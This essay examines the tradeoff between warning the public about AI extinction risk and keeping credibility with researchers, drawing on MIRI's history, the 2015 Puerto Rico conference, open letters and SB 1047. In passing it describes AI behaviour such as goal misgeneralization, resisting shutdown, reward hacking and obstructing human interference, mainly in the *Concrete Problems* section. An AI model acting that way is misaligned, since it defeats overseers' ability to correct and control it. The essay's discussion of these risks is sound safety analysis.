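# Warning the public about AI risk and keeping credibility with scientists and engineers

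## Two audiences for warnings about AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who think the risk is real have to decide whether to warn the general public, whose concern can influence governments, or researchers, who build AI systems and whose judgement about them other people trust. Researchers here are scientists and engineers with training in AI or a closely related technical field. Many have feared that a warning strong enough to get the public's attention would make researchers stop listening.

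Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, worried in their writing about machines slipping out of human control. Today that worry centres on superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the chance.

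Newcomers usually find the tendency the strangest part, and it requires no malice. Engineers train a system with examples and feedback, and the system can end up with a different goal from the one they intended. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but the fear is that a system able to hide its actions and resist shutdown could make the same kind of error.

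Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and experts disagree widely. Some consider it plausible; others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites evidence that AI systems already use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but treats it as evidence about separate components of the danger, not as proof that those systems could cause a full loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people also mean different things by "doom": literal extinction, the collapse of civilization, or the loss of control over society. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, lists extinction separately from disempowerment, in which the future turns out substantially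 worse than if humanity had stayed in charge.

Persuasion matters because the danger from AI, if it exists, depends on choices that people are still making. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides the ways of influencing those choices into two kinds. Extrinsic measures, such as regulation, constrain or reward AI developers from outside, whether or not they agree. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build safer systems, for instance through professional norms or messengers they respect. Researchers matter most directly to intrinsic measures, since they can change how they build, while the public matters to extrinsic ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, Noah Wilson argues for more outreach on the grounds that the largest social shifts came when public sentiment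 changed and forced institutions to respond, not from quiet conversations among experts.

### Some terms

Credibility is an audience's readiness to treat a speaker's claims as worth checking and probably made in good faith. When staff of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI warned of catastrophe in September 2026, some critics attributed the warnings to hype meant to raise the companies' valuations, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A listener who shares that suspicion has little reason to look into the warnings. Credibility does not guarantee agreement, since someone can find a speaker sincere, check the argument and still reject it.

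A view has fringe status when it is known as one that serious people in the field do not hold, whatever they privately think. Speakers who express such a view can lose credibility. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, prefaced a 2023 statement about extinction with the remark that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks.

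Belief is whether people think a risk is real, and salience is how high it ranks among the things they care about. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. The poll measured belief, but it didn't show how many of them would change a vote over it. Surveys can measure the two separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard both how large they thought the risk was and how much priority they would give to reducing it.

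The Overton window is the range of policies that someone can propose in public without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, and his former colleagues there stress that it describes what politicians can realistically support at a given time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, set out to bring a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development into the window. MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

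Journalists often use the term more loosely. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies it to the claim that AI could cause extinction, which is a belief, not a policy. Belief in that claim and support for a policy can change independently. For example, a legislator who regards talk of extinction as nonsense might still vote to restrict data centres because of electricity bills.

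### Three claims inside the tradeoff

The supposed tradeoff between warning the public and keeping credibility with scientists and engineers depends on three claims: that both audiences hear the same message, that what persuades one puts off the other, and that lost credibility is hard to regain. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the argument for keeping quiet in public is much weaker if any of them is false.

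Advocates cannot easily give the public one message and researchers another, because the two audiences overlap. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). Although the request was to the laboratories, many of the signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) had wanted to catch the public's attention. A good number of them did not share the letter's focus on existential risk. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, for example, cared far more about problems that AI was already causing. The letter reached both audiences, but the public could not have guessed from reading it why some of the experts had signed. These interviews cannot show what researchers who refused to sign thought of the letter, and those are the researchers with whom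 advocates risk losing credibility when they warn the public.

Advocates can vary the depth of what they tell each audience without changing their conclusion. MIRI plans basic material for policymakers, their advisers and the public, and continues harder discussions with technical people, partly so that someone competent holds its arguments to a high standard. A speaker who sounds calm in the press and frightened in private risks losing the trust of both audiences once they learn of the difference.

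It is not obvious that the public and researchers want incompatible things from warnings about AI. Science fiction is the usual example of a conflict. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), fear that people will take the subject less seriously than they should if it reminds them of exciting stories. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) passes on guidance for general audiences that similarly advises leaving out science fiction unless the interest it adds outweighs the loss of credibility. But this advice is about lay audiences, so the conflict between holding attention and sounding serious arises even when no researchers are listening. The same guidance recommends citing credible people who have spoken about the risk, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That points away from a tradeoff, since an advocate who wins over respected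 researchers can then cite them to the public.

Critch and Krueger describe a "cry wolf" effect. If too many alarms about existential safety turn out on reflection to have been unreasonable, the whole subject may come to seem inflammatory and not worth raising. MIRI expects a milder loss of credibility. It has rejected advice to hoard status and avoid seeming weird, accepting that some people will discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but expecting its reputation for straight talk to survive.

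These two positions concern slightly different things, since Critch and Krueger have in mind alarms that prove mistaken and MIRI has in mind a blunt manner. A blunt speaker whose nearer-term predictions hold up could plausibly regain credibility, but this would be harder for one who predicted a disaster by a certain year and was wrong. Audiences can't wait for an extinction to confirm the warning, so they have to judge it by the nearer-term predictions. Caution can also mislead them. Critch and Krueger cite work suggesting that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates for fear of seeming alarmist.

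How much this matters also depends on the time available. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years has no time to repair a reputation that would take ten years to mend, but also can't spend ten years persuading researchers before warning the public.

### An example with invented numbers

Even if all three claims are true, whether a public campaign is a mistake depends on how the two audiences together influence policy. The numbers here are invented only to illustrate the logic.

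Suppose public pressure for safety rules and expert assent to those rules are each measured from 0 to 1, and a loud campaign raises public pressure from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers expert assent from 0.4 to 0.2. If policy follows the average of the two, the campaign helps, because the average rises from 0.45 to 0.50. If public pressure counts only to the degree that experts let it through, policy follows the product instead, and the campaign hurts, because the product falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The campaign would break even if expert assent fell to 0.25 under multiplication, or to 0.1 under averaging.

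When expert assent acts as a gate, it multiplies public pressure, so the result depends on the proportional change in each. The campaign multiplied public pressure by 1.6, which could offset a loss of at most three eighths of expert assent, but assent fell by half, from 0.4 to 0.2. Had it started at 0.8 and fallen by the same 0.2, the product would have risen from 0.40 to 0.48. This is one argument for talking to researchers before anyone else, since the same loss does less damage once most of them already agree.

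The third claim, about regaining credibility, decides what happens next. Here are the same invented numbers with two possible sequels.

| Situation | Public pressure | Expert assent | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Just after it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Later: pressure lasts, assent recovers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Later: pressure fades, assent stays low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

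How long each effect lasts matters more than the choice between averaging and multiplying them. Under either rule, the campaign succeeds if the public remembers and experts forgive, and fails if the public forgets and experts hold a grudge.

Baum argues that rules provoke reactions among the people they bind, and that those reactions can decide whether the rules work. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed with hardly any enforcement, while some people think a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more burnt flags. If AI developers saw safety rules as the product of a panic, they might comply with the letter and no more. Baum's examples come from outside AI, so they show that developers' reactions could limit what safety rules achieve, but not by how much.

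MIRI says it does not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and does not think it has to. It does want to reach some of the advisers policymakers rely on, particularly those with national security experience, and it argues that regulation becomes more likely as public calls for it increase.

Both could be right about different policies. A rule about how to design a safe system needs willing and competent engineers to carry it out. A ban on training systems above a certain size depends less on their goodwill, though a government would still want someone it trusts to say the ban made sense. The example also treats public pressure and expert assent as independent, but they may not be. If the public follows the views of scientists, a fall in expert assent would eventually reduce public pressure too.

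### From 2000 to 2026

Advocates have changed their minds more than once about which audience to address first. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, at first to create a friendly self-improving AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it appointed an advocacy director in 2004 and ran yearly Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, open to both prominent thinkers and the general public. In 2009, by contrast, a panel of the main American association of AI scientists suggested outreach about how unlikely the "radical outcomes" were, as Yampolskiy recounts. Around 2013 the institute cut back its public outreach and turned to technical research. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a blog post based on asking around, reported that the predominant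 view among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for now and that even outreach to elites should wait. Two open letters brought the subject back into the news in 2023: the call for a pause in March and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in May, which had more than 350 signatories. Early in 2024 MIRI announced that it would now address policymakers and the public. Mass attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views within days. By Lichtenberg's count, a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

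## The case for persuading researchers first

From about 2013, MIRI and several allied groups tried mainly to persuade researchers and did little to reach the public. They reasoned that researchers decide what to build, that journalists and officials defer to researchers, that a simplified public message becomes distorted as it spreads, and that it is hard to be taken seriously after first coming across as a crank.

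A safety technique is useless until someone puts it into a working system, and only the people who design and train AI can do that. The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode featuring the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a danger that seemed obvious in the mid-2010s. AI researchers might unite in denying any risk, leaving safety advocates excluded, with ideas that nobody would use.

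The premise about deference is most plausible for officials. An official who hears that AI might end humanity can't check the argument, so they will naturally ask a computer science professor, and if the professor laughs, they will probably drop the matter. Researchers' endorsement also seems to help with officials. Leading researchers signed a letter on AI safety in January 2015, and by July MIRI was in talks with the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, about paying for work on the letter's concerns, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). The premise fits journalists less well. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that reporters covering the same letter recycled quotations from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher, and didn't interview the people who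 wrote it.

Distortion matters because the argument for the risk has several steps, from a slightly mistaken goal to a system that pursues it well enough to push humans aside. A headline reduces this to robots rising up against their makers, which drops the mistaken goal and adds malice. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed the replies he was tired of hearing, including that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent. He agreed, but people who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants either. A researcher who has seen only the headline can quickly refute it and conclude that the whole subject is silly.

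Without the fourth premise, the order would matter less, since advocates could alarm the public now and repair relations with the experts later. Tegmark remembers that good relations seemed far off before 2015. Some researchers felt threatened by the warnings and feared for their funding, and because they rarely met the people giving the warnings, each group thought the other crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. When AI safety has a bad reputation, people who are interested in it also keep quiet. Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) retells a story from one of the talks about a postdoc who hid his interest in the field from his professor, and later learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

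### MIRI cuts its public outreach

MIRI knew public outreach well, since its Singularity Summits had brought its ideas to thousands of people. In December 2012 it closed a deal to hand the Summits over to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company. The following spring, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards mathematics.

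MIRI gave two reasons for cutting back on outreach. It doubted that more outreach would add much to what earlier efforts had achieved. Also, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were starting to do the same job with a prestige that MIRI could not match. CSER had already had a round of press coverage in November 2012.

The 2013 decision supports the case for persuading researchers first less than it might seem to, because neither reason for it was that talking to the public does harm. The point about prestige concerns who should talk to the public, and MIRI was happy for Oxford and Cambridge to keep doing so.

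MIRI chose mathematics partly because its strategic research, on how AI might develop and what to do about it, often failed to interest academics. That research crossed disciplines, was necessarily speculative, and relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Researchers can work on a clearly stated mathematical problem without accepting those assumptions. Within hours after MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it.

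One such problem is what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Before a program rewrites itself, it would ideally prove that its successor reasons soundly. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the program can't prove this even about a successor that reasons exactly as it does. A logician can find this problem interesting without having any opinion about AI.

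MIRI counted that as an advantage, and it was one for getting work done, but it is a limitation for changing minds. A comment from Gowers on a proof doesn't reveal whether he thought superintelligence was dangerous, and an official who asked him about extinction would have heard whatever view Gowers already held.

### What the 2013 review found

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the problem of controlling superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which introduces them to related ideas such as careful reasoning or global catastrophic risks. Indirect outreach was meant to reduce inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener must accept before an argument makes sense.

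He estimated that about 40 people heard MIRI's talk at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 40 and 15 at two smaller technology companies, and 50 at a summit for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources. He could trace donations only to the summit, where the audience already knew much of the background. Staff tried several ways of presenting superintelligence at networking events, but these events produced "negligible value". MIRI also hosted two events, one to relaunch under its new name and one for James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. It invited several major journalists to each, but no major stories followed, and most of the 65 or 75 people who came were close friends of the institute.

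Indirect outreach did better, helped by *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about scientific thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of its opening chapters. When someone donated or contributed research for the first time, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had first come across MIRI or its circle, and the fan fiction had become the most common answer. He thought this was because it attracted people who wanted to reason better, whereas Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people interested in future technology, whose replies to basic arguments resembled free association.

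This evidence is weak. Fewer than 200 people heard the talks, and Muehlhauser, who called the review personal and qualitative, judged success mainly by donations and useful work for MIRI's mission. Asking the people who came what brought them also can't show how many more would have come by another route.

A more awkward problem with citing the review in favour of persuading researchers first is that students and staff at Stanford, Oxford and Facebook are much closer to the technical audience than to the general public. If inferential distance was too great for them, explaining the danger directly to engineers doesn't work very well either. Advocates had to find a way to approach researchers that didn't begin with superintelligence taking over the world.

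### A book for scholars

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did begin there, but in the style of a philosophy monograph. Muehlhauser expected to help promote it despite the cuts, because he classed it as outreach to researchers. Bostrom wrote in his preface that he had tried to make the book easy to read but hadn't quite succeeded, and that he had written it for an earlier version of himself. *Book review superintelligence*, which quotes the passage, criticizes the book's overly academic style and unexplained words like "irenic".

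The book became a surprise hit. Within a year Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were citing it, and Gates said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. The book made the argument carefully for scholars, but its famous readers passed a shorter version on to everyone else. This wasn't part of the plan, and it meant that many AI researchers probably first heard the argument from a billionaire rather than from the book.

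### A closed meeting and a mild letter

In January 2015 the newly founded Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark led, brought the two camps together at a hotel in Puerto Rico. His invitation paired a photograph of a man digging his car out of the snow with a photograph of the hotel's beach. The guests included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind and some of the field's best-known professors.

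The Future of Life Institute told no reporters beforehand about its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and invited none. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the reason as "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". Nobody could share a participant's statements without permission. For researchers who worried about their funding, these conditions removed most of the risk of taking the subject seriously at the conference.

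Senior researchers also made up most of the scientific organising committee, including Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The programme opened with talks on law and economics. A session on whether AI might rapidly improve itself to superintelligence came on the second evening and was cautiously titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

Nate Soares of MIRI arrived expecting objections and instead found quick agreement that many challenges lay ahead. According to The Last Invention, people who had thought each other crazy talked over lunch and wine and decided that the other person was fairly reasonable. These are the memories of people who wanted the meeting to succeed, and the researchers who accepted the invitation may have been more open than those who stayed away. Even so, the memories count somewhat against the fourth premise, because if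 one weekend could repair years of mutual contempt, a first impression that someone is a crank may not be so hard to undo, at least in person.

The open letter that followed is very gentle. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends research on making AI reliable and useful, and suggests that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". Its darkest phrases are "potential pitfalls" and a statement that AI systems must do what we want. It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, although the longer document attached to it has a section on fears about superintelligence. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, wrote the first drafts of both, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January, and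 the letter's total later passed 8,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it.

Two people involved with the letter explained its tone to Popular Science. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build something beneficial. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer-term concerns, and that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". The mild tone therefore matched Selman's own views and was not a tactic on his part. The 8,000 signatures show that researchers would support work on AI safety, but not that the signatories thought AI might kill everyone.

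The press sensationalized the letter despite this restraint. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had called it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. According to Popular Science, this happens when a reporter reads a document online, interviews none of its authors, and adds an old quotation from Musk or Hawking for drama, and an editor then writes a frightening headline. Days later Musk pledged $10 million for safety research, remarking that civilization might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. The magazine then had to add an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

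This episode is the best support for the claim that public messages become distorted, but it also weakens the advice people draw from it. The organisers had met in secret and written about as inoffensive a letter as they could, yet the press still ran headlines about a robot uprising. If careful wording doesn't prevent such headlines, avoiding them is a poor reason to be vague. The letter still gathered thousands more signatures after the headlines, though many may have come from outside AI research.

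Results came quickly among researchers. MIRI estimated that in mid-2014 fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A year later, Musk's money was funding grants, including $1.5 million to Bostrom for a new research centre and $300,000 to MIRI, and three major AI conferences had held or scheduled sessions on safety.

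The institute repeated the approach in 2017 at Asilomar in California. According to Alexander, the organisers put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of a few days on unemployment, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, so that anyone embarrassed by the topic could claim to have come for the rest. He thought it worked wonderfully. Prestigious researchers heard their peers call for an end to the taboo, and everyone applauded. He also joked that the conference made it common knowledge that everybody agreed, whether or not they did.

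### Ordinary engineering problems

Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the young researchers at Puerto Rico, were among the six people who then took a more technical approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI. They wrote that public discussion had highlighted extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, which weren't needed to discuss the subject productively and could lead to imprecise speculation. They proposed talking about accidents, in which a system designed for a task does something harmful and unexpected. They described five problems, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

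| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward when there is no mess, so it disables its own vision and finds none |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out someone's phone because people can check its choices only occasionally |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
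| Distributional shift | It takes habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The vase shows how an old worry becomes a research problem. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot according to the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the room's present state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 15 for breaking the vase. It now goes around the vase. But if it would also lose 5 points when a person rearranges the chairs, it has a reason to stop that person.

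A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is no longer penalized for other people's changes. This version fails in a different way, because a robot carrying a heavy box can do a lot of damage if it suddenly stops acting.

A reader who thinks superintelligence is nonsense can still see that this difficulty is real. It is also a small version of what Bostrom feared, which was a capable system that resists human interference because its goal was badly chosen. Amodei and colleagues left room for his concern by predicting that such challenges would become more important as AI advanced. Researchers could work on these problems, as on MIRI's mathematics, without having an opinion about extinction, but these problems were better suited to experiments on the systems that machine learning researchers were already building.

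In 2024, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* still called the framing a commonly cited taxonomy, while testing three of its five problems against real cases and looking for what it left out. Tegmark thinks much of the taboo faded once people realised that AI safety often meant hands-on technical work, not just calls to stop. That is plausible, but it means researchers had accepted the technical work, which they could do while still rejecting the warning.

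### Objections

Persuading a profession takes years, and there may not have been enough time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Tegmark said that AI was following the worst of the paths he had imagined. He said that powerful systems had turned out to be easier to build than he had hoped, which left less time for safety, and that nobody understood well how they worked.

Defenders can reply that the change from 2014 to 2017 was fast by academic standards, and that MIRI had tried public outreach first. It ran Summits for seven years, and two years after the last one the field still had only a handful of full-time alignment researchers. But MIRI wrote in 2015 that a sizable part of the new momentum could plausibly be traced to early summits, blogs and outreach. That early work may have supplied some of the people who later persuaded the researchers.

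A harsher objection is that the strategy supplied talent to the companies now racing to build superintelligence. At the end of 2015, Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, another guest at Puerto Rico. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, went on to run Anthropic. Altman and Amodei both signed the Asilomar principles, one of which was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. By 2025 Tegmark found it "very depressing" to reread the principles, because competition had compromised nearly all of them.

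It's hard to say how much of this the strategy caused, because AI was becoming lucrative and most of these people would probably have worked on it anyway. The usual reply is that someone was going to build these systems, and it is better for the builders to be worried. The Last Invention credits Puerto Rico with making safety an early priority at most of the major laboratories, which is roughly what the organisers wanted.

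The premise that researchers decide what to build was more accurate in 2015. Anthony Aguirre, who attended the conference for the Future of Life Institute, told Bloomberg Businessweek (*To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, 2023) that there weren't yet giant companies competing with one another at that time. This premise has weakened more than the other three, because worried engineers work for companies that have competitors, and persuading one company's staff does little about the pressure from the others.

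Bloomberg Businessweek adds that the 2015 documents don't mention the risk that self-interested companies would dominate AI. The participants may simply not have thought of it. But many of them worked for technology companies or hoped for their cooperation, and a more public process might have included someone with less reason to avoid offending those companies.

Meanwhile, the public learned little from the experts. Tegmark reported that most of the AI researchers at Puerto Rico put the chance of machines matching humans at every cognitive task within their lifetimes above 50 percent, but the letter gave no indication of this. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the head of CSER, told general readers that most experts thought human-level AI was "decades away at least". He also wrote that the public needed to be represented in the discussions, which was difficult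 because the public did not know about the meeting until it was over.

The best defence of persuading researchers first is that it never ruled out appealing to the public later. In 2015 there was no obvious law for an alarmed citizen to demand. The Future of Life Institute spent years making the subject respectable before it made blunter public appeals, with a 2023 letter calling for a pause and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the mild 2015 letter, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This is the sequence we would expect if the strategy worked, but it doesn't show that the strategy caused it.

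MIRI's own assessment became gloomier. In July 2015 it expected some people to look back on Puerto Rico as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. Late in 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had become so pessimistic about solving alignment in time that it had made public communication and policy its top priority. Far more researchers were working on safety than in 2013, but MIRI had come to believe that most were not working on the hardest part of the problem.

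## The case for warning everyone in plain terms

MIRI turned to the public partly because it was pessimistic about alignment, but also because the public and policymakers had reacted better to talk of extinction than it had expected, as it explained early in 2024. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs, the computations that produce AI systems. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was, while senators and their staff took notes.

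### MIRI's communications strategy

The strategy MIRI published in May 2024 aims solely to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Most campaigns can accept getting half of what they ask for, but MIRI thinks half would be useless here, because companies following a weak rule could still build something that kills everyone. It expects legislators to compromise on any safety bill unless they believe that their own children will die. By this reasoning, an advocate gains nothing by offering them a more acceptable worry instead.

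MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach some of their advisers, since some policymakers lack the background to check its claims. The general public matters because elected officials want to please voters, and MIRI thinks public calls for a shutdown help even if not everyone supports one.

MIRI doesn't think it needs most AI experts and puts its hopes in advisers with a national security background. It is in effect betting that an official who can't judge the argument will ask a retired general rather than a computer science professor.

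MIRI still wants technical readers to test its arguments. It regards them as its best advocates and the people least likely to fall for a charismatic campaign on the other side. This is an odd request, since MIRI has already decided that it doesn't need to convince them, and it names no finding by technical critics that would make it withdraw the message.

MIRI gave three reasons for rejecting the advice to be diplomatic and save up credibility. First, many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as those MIRI wants.

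The point about other groups doesn't support bluntness for everyone, because if MIRI is useful because the rest of the field is diplomatic, someone has to stay diplomatic. Scott Alexander, who once gave out AI safety grants, asked MIRI why he should fund it when other groups had Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton as a spokesman. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". Alexander added that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused, so they can't very well offer moral clarity themselves.

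Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also dissented. She expected more from technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at government science advisers and decision makers in AI companies. She thought building a research consensus would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement worried about what would happen if MIRI told everyone that alignment is very hard and the next few years then brought progress, or something most people can't distinguish from progress. MIRI and its allies might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. MIRI replied that it makes the claim because it believes it, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That is a fair answer if the progress is real, but it doesn't address illusory progress, which would lead the public to stop trusting MIRI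 even though MIRI was right.

### Soares on embarrassment and dilution

Nate Soares wants everyone who fears AI to be blunt about it, even people who work in policy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 MIRI essay, he argues that listeners tend to adopt the speaker's attitude. They are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat than if the speaker seems ashamed to believe in it.

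He also thinks the embarrassment is outdated. Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers have voiced the same concern, so a speaker can ask a dismissive listener what they know that those people don't. Nobody could have made this argument in 2013. It relies on the credibility of researchers like Hinton, who signed the mild 2015 letter long before he signed anything about extinction. Some of the credibility that the blunt strategy relies on may therefore have come from the patient one.

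At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest response was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. But the official was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

Soares thinks that diluting the message also makes the speaker look dishonest. He argues that people who really believed AI was about to kill everyone would ask for more than annual reports, and that listeners find the mismatch "fishy" even when they can't say what is wrong. But someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, or who sees reporting rules as a first step, could sincerely ask for annual reports.

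### Who would endorse the book

His main evidence is how people responded to requests to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. The book makes the argument without softening it, so he treated the responses as a test of bluntness.

| People approached | Response, as Soares reports it |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (seven, as he recalls) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
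| People with some distant personal connection to the authors | Almost all thought the issue important, and most gave a solid endorsement |
| Famous people who received an unexpected email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many said they don't endorse books, but invited the authors on their shows |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some gave private praise |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |

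Soares says this evidence is "filtered in some ways and not in others". Five out of seven is impressive for a group with no obvious reason to be kind to MIRI. But he doesn't explain how he picked the seven, and the authors' record of whom they had asked soon became chaotic. People who dislike a book also tend to say they are busy, so a count of endorsements will miss most of the hostility. Nobody sent the same people a milder book to see whether they would have liked it just as much. When a reader remarked on how little cherry-picking there had been, one of the people behind the book answered that the endorsements would have been surprising even with as much cherry-picking as possible, because endorsements like these usually can't be found at all.

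The last row is the one that matters for credibility with researchers, and it is nearly empty. Most people who work in AI may have stayed silent because they thought the book was wrong, because their employers would have minded, or because they didn't want their names attached to that title. The first reason would count against the blunt strategy, but the second would be very weak evidence about it.

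### One veto, two lessons

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's description, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft it. He advised making the bill much more explicit about extinction and including rules strong enough to prevent it. The drafters wrote something milder, the legislature weakened it further and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

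One of the drafters of SB 1047 concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a more watered-down version might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulations would set the US behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that they would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians believed they were dealing with an ordinary young industry, because the bill's supporters hadn't made clear that it was about extinction. The remarks are weak evidence about SB 1047, though, because they concern regulation in general and neither man could vote on a California bill.

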